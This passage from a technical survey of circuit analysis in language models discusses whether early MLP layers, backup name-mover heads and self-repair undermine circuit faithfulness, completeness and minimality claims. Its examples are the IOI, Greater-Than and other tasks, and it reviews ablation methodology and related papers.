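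The eleven later MLPs therefore matter as a group, although each looks dispensable by itself. Their functions may overlap enough that any one of them can be replaced, or some may compensate when others are replaced, as backup heads do, or the damage from eleven replacements may add up.

The names in the prompts are random, so a model that had lost all information about them would have a mean logit difference of about zero. The mean here is −1.1, so some information about the names still gets through and favours the wrong one. The model may favour the repeated name because the heads can copy it from two positions, but Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

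The MLP0 ablation replaced the layer's output with its average over ABC prompts with the same template, in which most words never change. MLP0's average output at "went" is therefore close to its normal output there, while its average at a name blends many names. So the ablation mostly deletes what MLP0 adds about particular names, places and objects. It can't affect the two duplicate-token heads in layer 0, which run before MLP0.

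The templates also limit how MLP0 could affect the answer. Every IOI prompt ends in "to", so at the last position MLP0 always receives that word plus any information the layer 0 heads move there. If those heads don't move information about the names, MLP0's direct contribution to the logits can't favour the correct name, and most of the damage must come through later components that read MLP0's output at the name positions.

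### MLP0 as an extension of the embedding

The usual interpretation is that MLP0 extends the token embedding. The embedding is a lookup table, in which a token gets the same vector wherever it occurs. On this view, MLP0 is in effect a second lookup table, and later layers treat the sum of the two as the token's real embedding. Leaving aside the output of the layer 0 heads, the stream after the first layer is then

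$$x_1 \approx e(t) + p + f(t)$$

where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, $p$ encodes its position and $f(t)$ is MLP0's output, treated as a function of the token alone. If this is right, ablating MLP0 is like garbling the prompt. It would ruin almost any task and reveal little about how the model does this one.

The copying test for the name movers is consistent with this, since it started from a name's vector after MLP0 and nearly always recovered the name. For the negative name movers, with the sign of their output reversed, the test succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The vector after MLP0 is evidently in a form these heads can use. But the test doesn't isolate MLP0's contribution, which would require computing the same score from the raw embeddings.

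More direct evidence comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to predict an end year for a war that is later than its start year. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found no attention head that mattered as an input to MLP0 at the position of the start year, and inferred that MLP0 depends mainly on the token embeddings. They measured only the effect on this task, so MLP0 could still use context elsewhere.

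Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a subset of a language model's weights that could make bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token, as when "York" follows "New". They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that set some of them to zero so that the rest would reproduce bigram probabilities. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce surprisals (negative log probabilities) that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The first MLP held more of these weights than any other layer.

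Chang and Bergen also measured how far each layer's activations are from the input embeddings and from the model's final activations, using the median angle of a fitted linear map. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the angle from the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the angle from the final activations from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The first layer therefore begins to turn information about the current token into a guess about the next one. A lookup table could do this, but its entries would have to include information about the likely next token as well as the current one.

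The location of these subnetworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mask search also concentrated on the first MLP in models with random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that this may come from the architecture and the training objective, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers. Their ablation result is more convincing, because removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model badly damaged its predictions, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread across the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. However, the ablation removed the whole subnetwork, including its attention weights, which made up 17.9% of it in the Pythia model.

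### Words made of several tokens

A single-token lookup can't recover the meaning of every word, because many words span several tokens. For example, GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and nothing stored under "tarian" alone can give the word's meaning. Researchers call joining such pieces detokenisation and believe it happens in the early layers.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model at all. They rewrote the attention score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ as a sum of six terms, one of which compares only the two tokens:

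$$\frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the scales that layer normalisation divides by. For the token "iens", the earlier token with the highest value in heads 0.4 and 0.7 is "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", head 0.7 favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, so all the terms together direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word or name. Head 0.7 was the best at picking out real token pairs, with an average score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

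All of this happens before MLP0 runs, so MLP0's input already contains some context. The lookup view still holds if $f$ takes a word or name as input instead of a single token.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the next step, in which an MLP combines a small signal from attention with the embedding of the word's later token. Zero-ablating the layer 1 MLP at the second token reduced a score for reaching the word's usual representation from 0.95 to 0.78. Ablating the layer 0 MLP caused a similar drop, while ablation beyond layer 3 left the score above 0.93. This step, which might be described as extending the embedding, is therefore spread over several early layers.

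### What would count against the lookup view

The lookup view would be wrong for IOI if the circuit used information from MLP0 that depends on the rest of the sentence. The obvious candidate is whether a name is repeated. The layer 0 duplicate-token heads write to the position of the second "John" before MLP0 reads it, so MLP0 could contain neurons that respond to a repeated name. Such neurons would help with the first step of the circuit's algorithm.

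A researcher could test this by building a lookup table of MLP0's average output for each token over many unrelated texts, then using these averages in place of its real output on IOI prompts. If the logit difference stayed near 3.56, MLP0 would be working as an embedding on this task. If it fell, the researcher could look for the cause by taking MLP0's output at "John" from a sentence that mentions him only once, at the same token position, and patching it in at the second "John" of an IOI prompt. Another drop in the logit difference would mean that MLP0 normally passes on something about the repetition.

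The existing prompts make it hard to see how much the heads depend on early processing. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects so that averages would line up across prompts. Hanna and colleagues excluded years that GPT-2 reads as one token, so all their years split into a century and two digits. These controls are sensible, but they keep the work of the early layers nearly uniform. If a name were split into two tokens, the early MLPs might have to join them before the name movers could use the name.

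### A grammar circuit that starts at layer 1

Even if the first MLP only looks up words, the information it retrieves may be a step in the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The circuit it describes has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of verb forms.

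Yao and colleagues replaced the whole MLP of one layer at the subject with its average output there, and measured the loss, meaning the negative log probability of the right verb:

| Prompts | MLP ablated | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 template sentences | Layer 0 | 4.05 | 4.86 |
| 192 template sentences | Layer 5 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| 80 Wikipedia sentences | Layer 0 | 2.08 | 2.90 |
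| 80 Wikipedia sentences | Layer 5 | 2.08 | 2.07 |

Ablating layer 0's MLP adds about 0.82 to the loss, which cuts the typical probability of the right verb by more than half. Ablating layer 5's MLP leaves the loss almost unchanged.

Because the damage at layer 0 was so general, Yao and colleagues left that MLP out and judged their circuit against a limited scope: the MLPs of layers 1 to 12 at the subject, the layer 13 head, and the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 at the end. The circuit does well within this scope. Replacing its activations with averages removes 78% of the model's preference for the right verb form, compared with 83% when everything in the scope is replaced. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0's MLP may construct the number feature that their circuit transports.

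The loss figures can't confirm this because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct verb. Suppose the ablation lowered the probability of "are" from 2% to 0.9% and that of "is" from 0.2% to 0.09%. The loss would rise by 0.8, but the model would still prefer "are" by ten to one. It would be worse at predicting that a verb comes next, but just as good at choosing between singular and plural. A better test would swap layer 0's MLP output between "key" and "keys" and measure how much the preference for "are" over "is" changes.

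The circuit's first neuron fits the suggestion. It is in layer 1, and its average activation is 1.80 on plural nouns but about −0.1 on both singular nouns and other words, so information about grammatical number is available by that layer. However, the embedding of "keys" may already contain this information, which would leave layer 0's MLP little to construct.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit is not the complete mechanism. Their case still undermines a common defence of leaving out layer 0, that it does general processing every task needs. The fact that "keys" is plural is useful for many tasks, but it is also the first information the model needs to choose "are". An account of agreement that starts with the noun's number already represented explains how the model uses this information but not where it comes from.

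### A circuit whose main parts are MLPs

The Greater-Than circuit shows that MLPs can perform the main computation in a task, and that researchers can include them in a circuit. Hanna and colleagues measured how much more total probability GPT-2 small assigns to valid end years than to invalid ones, and the difference averaged 81.7%. To corrupt the prompts, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which makes almost any end year valid.

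Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits by path patching, testing both MLPs and attention heads. The largest direct contributions came from MLPs 8 to 11 at the last position. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the starting year to that position, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for later years. To see which years each MLP promotes, they multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the starting one, while MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the next fifty years.

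A component's direct effect on the logits can differ greatly from its effect through later components. Corrupting MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%, so measuring only direct effects would underrate MLP 8. For MLP 10, corrupting the direct path lowered performance by 56%, and corrupting the paths through later MLPs lowered it by 16%.

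Within MLP 10, no single neuron makes the comparison, because a neuron's activation can only scale a fixed pattern of preferences over years. The sum of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of it, and adding more sharpens the cut-off. (Later researchers used transcoders to break these MLPs into learned features.)

The model kept 89.5% of its performance when only the circuit's paths received the real prompt. Corrupting only those paths lowered the measure to −36.6%, meaning the model preferred invalid years.

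This circuit also leaves out early layers. It starts at the attention heads, which receive their normal inputs, so MLPs 0 to 3 still contribute normally through those heads. But their direct contributions to MLPs 8 to 11 come from the corrupted prompt. The same experiment can therefore keep a layer intact on one path and ablate it on another, so "excluded" describes the path more accurately than the layer.

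Hanna and colleagues then tested the early layers. At the year's position, the heads' values depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. When they allowed the heads' keys and values to use only these sources, the circuit kept 98.3% of its earlier performance. This result supports a specific claim about what the heads need, whereas the smaller circuit relied on an assumption. It doesn't explain what the four MLPs do. They may not need to order the years, since the years' raw embeddings are already arranged roughly by size.

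### Arithmetic with half the model untouched

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, left out far more. They asked whether Llama-3-8B uses the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. They found candidate neurons for each format and kept those common to all three. Up to a few hundred of these neurons per layer were enough to recover nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, more than random sets of the same size did.

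To test these neurons, Naganna and colleagues replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards with averages. Every attention head, and every MLP in the first sixteen of the model's 32 layers, ran as usual. They chose the later layers because a simple classifier could not reliably read the answer from the residual stream before about layer 19. But earlier layers may already have done much of the computation that leads to the answer. Those layers have to identify the numbers and the operation, which in a word problem means working out from the wording whether to add or subtract.

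The choice also affects the headline finding that the three formats share neurons. If the first sixteen layers translate all three formats into a common form, the later neurons would look the same for every format even though the model handles the formats quite differently at first. The sharing would be real but limited to the computation after the translation.

The untouched layers also raise the circuit's faithfulness score. A faithfulness of zero corresponds to the model with all attention heads and all MLPs ablated, but the circuit keeps all the heads and half the MLPs whichever neurons it includes. Suppose the full model scores 1, the fully ablated model scores 0.2, and ablating every MLP neuron from layer 16 upwards leaves a score of 0.6. A circuit with no neurons would then have a faithfulness of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%. The random sets are a useful safeguard because the untouched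 layers raise their scores in the same way.

In their results, Naganna and colleagues say that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "within the late-layer MLPs", with attention and the earlier layers intact. Their experiments support this claim. In their conclusion, they drop the qualification and call the neurons necessary and sufficient for correct computation, which the experiments can't show.

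### How to test an excluded layer

A large drop after ablating an early MLP has at least three possible explanations. The layer may do general token processing that many tasks need, it may compute something specific to this task, or the replacement values may have disrupted the rest of the network. No single experiment can tell these apart, but six together can come close:

| Test | Suggests general token processing | Suggests task computation | Suggests ablation damage |
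|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the layer alone, then with others | Similar losses on unrelated tasks | Losses mainly on this task | Losses that grow with the number of layers, whichever they are |
| Separate direct from indirect effects | Effects that pass through many later components | A direct effect on the answer, or one through a few circuit components | Effects through components that normally play no part |
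| Ablate at one position at a time | Losses at any word the answer depends on | Losses where the circuit performs a particular step | Losses even at words irrelevant to the answer |
| Vary the reference prompts | No loss if the words stay the same and the context changes | A loss if the task-relevant context changes | A loss that depends on the type of replacement |
| Patch from an unrelated prompt | Recovery only if the prompts share the relevant word | Recovery only if they share the relevant relation | The same result from relevant and irrelevant prompts |
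| Compare later attention and activations | Heads attend as usual but copy the wrong content | Specific heads lose a specific signal | Values that no ordinary prompt produces |

Joint ablation is necessary because the effects of single layers don't add up. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma-4 on an image task. Zeroing the MLP outputs of layers 19, 20 and 21 at the image tokens, one layer at a time, changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002. Those changes sum to a small improvement, but zeroing all three layers together raised the loss by 0.044. The contrast is much larger in IOI. When a joint ablation does great harm, researchers should also ablate other groups of the same size to check that the harm isn't due only to the number of layers replaced.

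The Gemma experiment also shows that the effect of an ablation can depend on token position. Zeroing the same three MLPs at the text tokens raised the loss by 0.678, about fifteen times as much as at the image tokens. Zeroing them at every position would have raised it by 0.696 and hidden the difference. In a circuit study, a researcher could ablate MLP0 only at the first "Mary", only at the second "John" or only at the place name. If ablating it at the place name hurt performance, the damage would be hard to explain as a loss of information about who gave what to whom.

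The choice of reference prompts determines which information ablation removes. ABC prompts change the names, so averaging over them removes both the identity of a name and the fact that it is repeated. Prompts that keep "John" in place and change only the earlier names would remove only the repetition. If ablating MLP0 did no harm with these prompts but reversed the answer with ABC prompts, MLP0 would be supplying the name itself.

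An unrelated prompt is a useful control in experiments that restore activations, because restoring the output of MLP0, the MLP in layer 0, can produce high scores for a trivial reason. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, restoring MLP0's clean output at that word may bring back most of the answer, since later layers read the word from that output. This would show where the word's identity enters the computation, but not that MLP0 solves the task. If MLP0's output from an unrelated prompt raised the score just as much, the experiment wouldn't reliably show even where the word's identity enters.

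Yao and colleagues used a good version of this control on the parts outside their circuit but within its scope. They replaced these parts' activations with ones from randomly chosen sentences and measured the preference for the right verb form as a difference in log probability. The difference was 3.48 before the change, 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same grammatical number, and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. The last two figures are close, so the experiment gave no sign that the replaced parts carry number. Neither is below the original figure, so there was also no sign of damage or of the loss of something more general. The same experiment on layer 0's MLP would help settle what that layer contributes.

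Attention patterns in later layers can then show why an ablation hurts performance. If the name movers still attended to "Mary" after an ablation of MLP0 but no longer raised the "Mary" logit, information about the name would be missing. If they copied normally but attended to "John", the ablation would have disrupted the signals that determine where they attend. If their attention spread over unrelated words, or their inputs reached magnitudes never seen on real text, the ablation would be poor evidence of MLP0's normal role.

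### Whether a circuit should list its early layers

There is a reasonable case for leaving MLP0 out of a circuit diagram. If it prepares words the same way for every task, listing it each time would be like listing the tokeniser. Including the early layers would also make most circuits much larger without adding task-specific information. Evidence from IOI and Greater-Than is compatible with this, since in both tasks MLP0 seems to supply later heads with the identity of a name or a year.

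This justifies leaving the layers out of the diagram, but they may still do something specific to the task. Researchers could state which layers they left running and score the circuit against a baseline in which those layers also run, so that the score reflects only what the circuit adds.

Chang and Bergen propose a stricter alternative to leaving whole layers running, which is to add a circuit to a bigram subnetwork, whose behaviour is simple and well defined for any text. If the circuit produced the expected behaviour there, it could not be relying on unexplained computation elsewhere in the model. The IOI circuit may well fail this test. With every attention head and MLP0 intact, ablating the other eleven MLPs was enough to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name, and the test would leave only the circuit's 26 heads and a subnetwork concentrated in MLP0.

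## Parts outside the circuit that can do the same job

Even if a circuit works when a test ablates the components outside it, the full model may still use some of those components for the same job, or may use them as backups when part of the circuit fails. In either case, the circuit is only part of the model's mechanism.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found this problem while checking whether they had missed any heads that copy names. When they ablated all three name movers, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads had the largest direct effects on the answer.

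Wang and colleagues repeated path patching in the damaged model and found that heads that had slightly favoured the right name were now the main contributors. The negative name movers worked against the right name less strongly, and one of them, 10.7, now favoured it. They added eight of the newly important heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of these, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, attend and copy much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

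*Conditional Co-Ablation* confirms that the change in these heads helps preserve the answer. On its prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs during the same ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

### Completeness and minimality

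The backups led Wang and colleagues to define two tests in addition to faithfulness. Let $F$ be the mean logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. The circuit is complete if, for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the following gap is small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

$C \setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ also ablated, and $M \setminus K$ is the full model with only $K$ ablated. The test checks whether the circuit and the model still match after $K$ is ablated in both.

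Take the model from their thought experiment, with duplicate circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$. Suppose a working model has a logit difference of 3.5 and a broken one has 0. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ would see this:

| Set ablated ($K$) | $C_1$ without $K$ | Full model without $K$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| All of $C_1$ | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first row is the ordinary faithfulness test, which $C_1$ passes. The second row shows that $C_1$ omits another circuit that can do the same job, because the model still works without $C_1$. The two circuits together don't have this omission.

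Minimality asks whether every component in the circuit is needed. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundancy. In the combined circuit, ablating one component of $C_1$ does not change the score while $C_2$ still works. If the researcher ablates $C_2$ first, ablating the same component lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, so the component passes the test.

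A full completeness test of the IOI circuit would cover all of the roughly 67 million subsets of its 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the S-inhibition heads, gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then searched greedily for bad cases, adding one head at a time to the subset $K$, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets they found mix heads from several classes (one contains two name movers, two induction-type heads and a previous-token head), so it's hard to say what the circuit is missing.

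The good result for whole classes is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the class tests repeats the name mover ablation that Wang and colleagues used to find the backups. The 13-head naïve circuit, which has no backups, did much worse than the larger circuit on random subsets and whole classes. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so the extra heads fixed the failures the researchers already knew about and left others.

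In the minimality test, removing each head in the 26-head circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. Some heads barely passed. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference by 0.04, and only after the name movers and negative name movers had been removed.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

Niels and Iván, researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, showed that these formulas don't always match the ideas behind them. In one of their examples, node A does a task perfectly by itself. A second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the model adds the three outputs. Ablation sets a node's output to zero, and a circuit scores 1 if it does the task and 0 if it doesn't.

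| Circuit | Score | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | Yes |

The three-node circuit counts as minimal because removing either constant alone makes the total wrong, even though removing both does no harm. The circuit of A and +1 counts as incomplete, but removing a node can make it complete. This happens because $K$ can be the empty set, so any unfaithful circuit is incomplete, whether it has too few parts or too many. The verdicts also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the two constants form a single node, the three-part circuit is no longer minimal.

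Mean ablation would avoid the problem in this example because it would replace each constant with itself. It wouldn't help if the two outputs varied from prompt to prompt but always cancelled. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar example, a small logical network in which pairs of components cancel, to distinguish four notions of minimality. A stricter notion requires that no group of components can be removed, rather than just no single component, but checking every group takes as much computation as a full completeness test.

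### How self-repair works

Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for an ablated one. It also occurs outside IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a language model during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect, mostly in later layers, when single heads were ablated on ordinary training text, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

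Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case.

Some of what looks like a backup taking over is closer to other heads suppressing the answer less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the negative name movers, which lower the scores of names that earlier heads have promoted. Ablating the name movers in layer 9 reduces support for "Mary", so the two negative name movers attend to it less and lower its score less. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair on IOI, measured as their share of the total change in later components' direct effects. The backup heads instead attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

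Layer normalisation could also produce apparent self-repair by enlarging the contributions that remain after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by holding the layer-norm divisors at their values from before the ablation. The backups' effect still grew by about 80% as much as it did without this control, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth in IOI.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general comes from influences that are already active in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the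 value from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict is approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the altered neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to them. A component with an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.2 and a $\gamma_r$ of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 when the neurons' signal is removed and 0.7 when that signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the first two values would think a backup had switched on, though $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are the same in all three cases.

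Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines, not the flat line followed by a rise that a real switch would give. These lines also predicted the contributions at doses they had not used for fitting. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded reliably to the altered neurons, 52 of them in the opposing direction. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the rule, all of the opposing kind. The other three may need a different explanation, and the main experiments cover only one task.

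### Why testing components one at a time hides causes

Self-repair distorts any ranking that scores each component by ablating it alone. The main component looks unimportant because others compensate for it, and a backup looks unimportant because the main component is still working.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the distortion by testing each IOI head in two ways. They put its corrupted activation into a clean run and recorded how much the logit difference fell. They also put its clean activation into a corrupted run and recorded how much the logit difference rose. If the head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, the two numbers would be equal. They call the difference an interaction effect:

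$$\text{loss when corrupted} = \text{gain when restored} + \text{interaction}$$

Name mover 9.9 has a gain of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, so its loss is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by gain, but between 15th and 128th by loss.

Ranking heads by gain also fails to recover the whole circuit, but it misses different heads than ranking by loss does. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by loss, but most drop out of the top 26 by gain. Restoring one of them alone does little, because the heads that would use its signal are still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

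Interactions also occur between groups of heads. With activations from corrupted prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated. They clearly affect the answer, but as a group they do not duplicate the circuit.

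These effects are largely absent from the compiled models that researchers use to check search methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 such models. So a method that perfectly recovers a compiled circuit may still miss backups in a trained model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart. It therefore measures each head's effect twice, before and after ablating a chosen main set, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

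To test the ranking, the researchers ablated the name movers in both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting falls in logit difference. Without backup heads in the circuit, the two falls differed by 0.47. Including Wang and colleagues' eight backups reduced this gap to 0.30, and including the eight highest-ranked heads instead reduced it to 0.24. Eight random heads did not reduce it. The method requires the researcher to know the main components in advance.

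### Pinning downstream components

*Slaying the Hydra*, from October 2026, proposes a remedy that doesn't require a known main set. It uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. The comparison gives the right result if Billy's rock is held fixed as never hitting the bottle, because the bottle then survives without Suzy's throw.

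In a network, the researcher holds components downstream of the ablated ones at their normal values so that they can't compensate. The paper calls these pinned components witnesses. If $Y$ is the logit difference, $M$ the components under test, $W$ the witnesses, $x$ the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, the effect of $M$ is

$$Y(x, M(x), W(x)) - Y(x, M(x'), W(x))$$

The researcher rarely knows which components might compensate, so the method averages this effect over many choices of witnesses. On IOI, pinning reverses the order of the two groups of heads:

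| | Effect without pinning | Effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Pinning the witnesses also blocks a component's ordinary influence through them. This matters little for name movers, which write directly to the logits. But a duplicate-token head affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads, so pinning those heads would hide most of its effect.

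The same paper introduces a search method that tests sets of heads, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. This improved the circuits in all three models. Pinning was less reliable. Pinning every eligible witness worsened all three of the paper's measures of circuit quality in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and improved only one of them in a Qwen model. With one setting per model, the complete method was only slightly better on average than exact one-at-a-time ablation. Pinning can correct a misleading ranking, as it did in the IOI results, but those results don't establish that it works in general.

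### Necessity and task specificity

Researchers can also reverse the faithfulness test and ablate the circuit itself, to see how much the model depends on it. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the result kill. With $m$ as the mean logit difference and $\varnothing$ as the model with every candidate component ablated, it is

$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A low score suggests that something outside the circuit can do the same job. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, the IOI circuit with its backups would score 4.75/3.68, or about 1.3. The remaining heads therefore can't replace the whole circuit, though some can replace parts of it.

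Another check is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After each circuit's edges were deleted, a new EAP-IG search found almost nothing in any of the four models. This is good evidence against a separate, compact second circuit. However, the check would probably miss backups like those in IOI, which use the same S-inhibition signals as the name movers and would fail once those signals were gone.

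Removing parts that every task needs would also produce a high kill score, so the paper defines a second measure, net, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. If ablating a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.5 and 0.1 on two others, its net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. In the Qwen model, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. The method kept selecting the same heads for different tasks.

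*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this problem across six tasks and five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They compared ablating this circuit with ablating a control set $R$, drawn at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLPs:

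$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus C)}{\text{acc}(M)}$$

Suppose the intact model's accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 72% after ablating the control set and 27% after ablating the circuit. Necessity is then (72 − 27)/90, or 0.5. The control accounts for the damage that any ablation of that size would do. Necessity was clearly positive for every one of the six tasks except evaluating logical expressions.

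The researchers then ablated circuits belonging to other tasks. The table gives the typical share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, and how much more accuracy a task lost from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's:

| Units in the circuit | Search method | Share belonging to the task circuit | Extra loss from own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
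| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are far more specific, but few of the same neurons recur across prompts. The result for heads and MLPs was the same with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

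The circuits lack specificity because they share components. On a scale where 1 means identical, EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. One of the three shared heads attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Comparing a circuit with a random set of components can't reveal this problem, because ablating generally important components does more damage than ablating random ones on almost any task.

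For most tasks, the components found in one task's circuit but not in another's were no more specific to that task than the components the two circuits shared. Addition was an exception. Ablating its unshared components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

The shared MLPs may still be essential to each task, as MLP0 seems to be. But the damage from ablating them is poor evidence that a circuit is specific to one task.

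### Whether a silent backup belongs in the account

The completeness test requires a circuit to include every backup. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that people can argue for or against.

One argument against including backups is that most circuit studies try to explain how the model answers ordinary prompts. A component that contributes nothing on those prompts plays no part in the answers, even if it might be useful after an ablation. Adding every component that could matter also makes the explanation harder to follow. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 79 heads that kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. Adding heads that matter when the label is a word, some of which work against the answer, brought the total to 189, and the paper acknowledges that this is no longer a sparse circuit.

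*Conditional Co-Ablation* argues instead that an explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how responsibility shifts when part of the model fails. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the explanation, because ablating the three name movers would barely affect GPT-2 small's ability to identify indirect objects. It also matters for predicting behaviour on new prompts. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow slice of a model's inputs. A head that is idle on IOI sentences probably does something on other inputs, and most of the backup heads do seem to help the model continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

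A circuit can leave out a truly silent backup if researchers use it only to describe the intact model on a stated set of prompts, but it has to include the backup if they use it to predict what an intervention will do.

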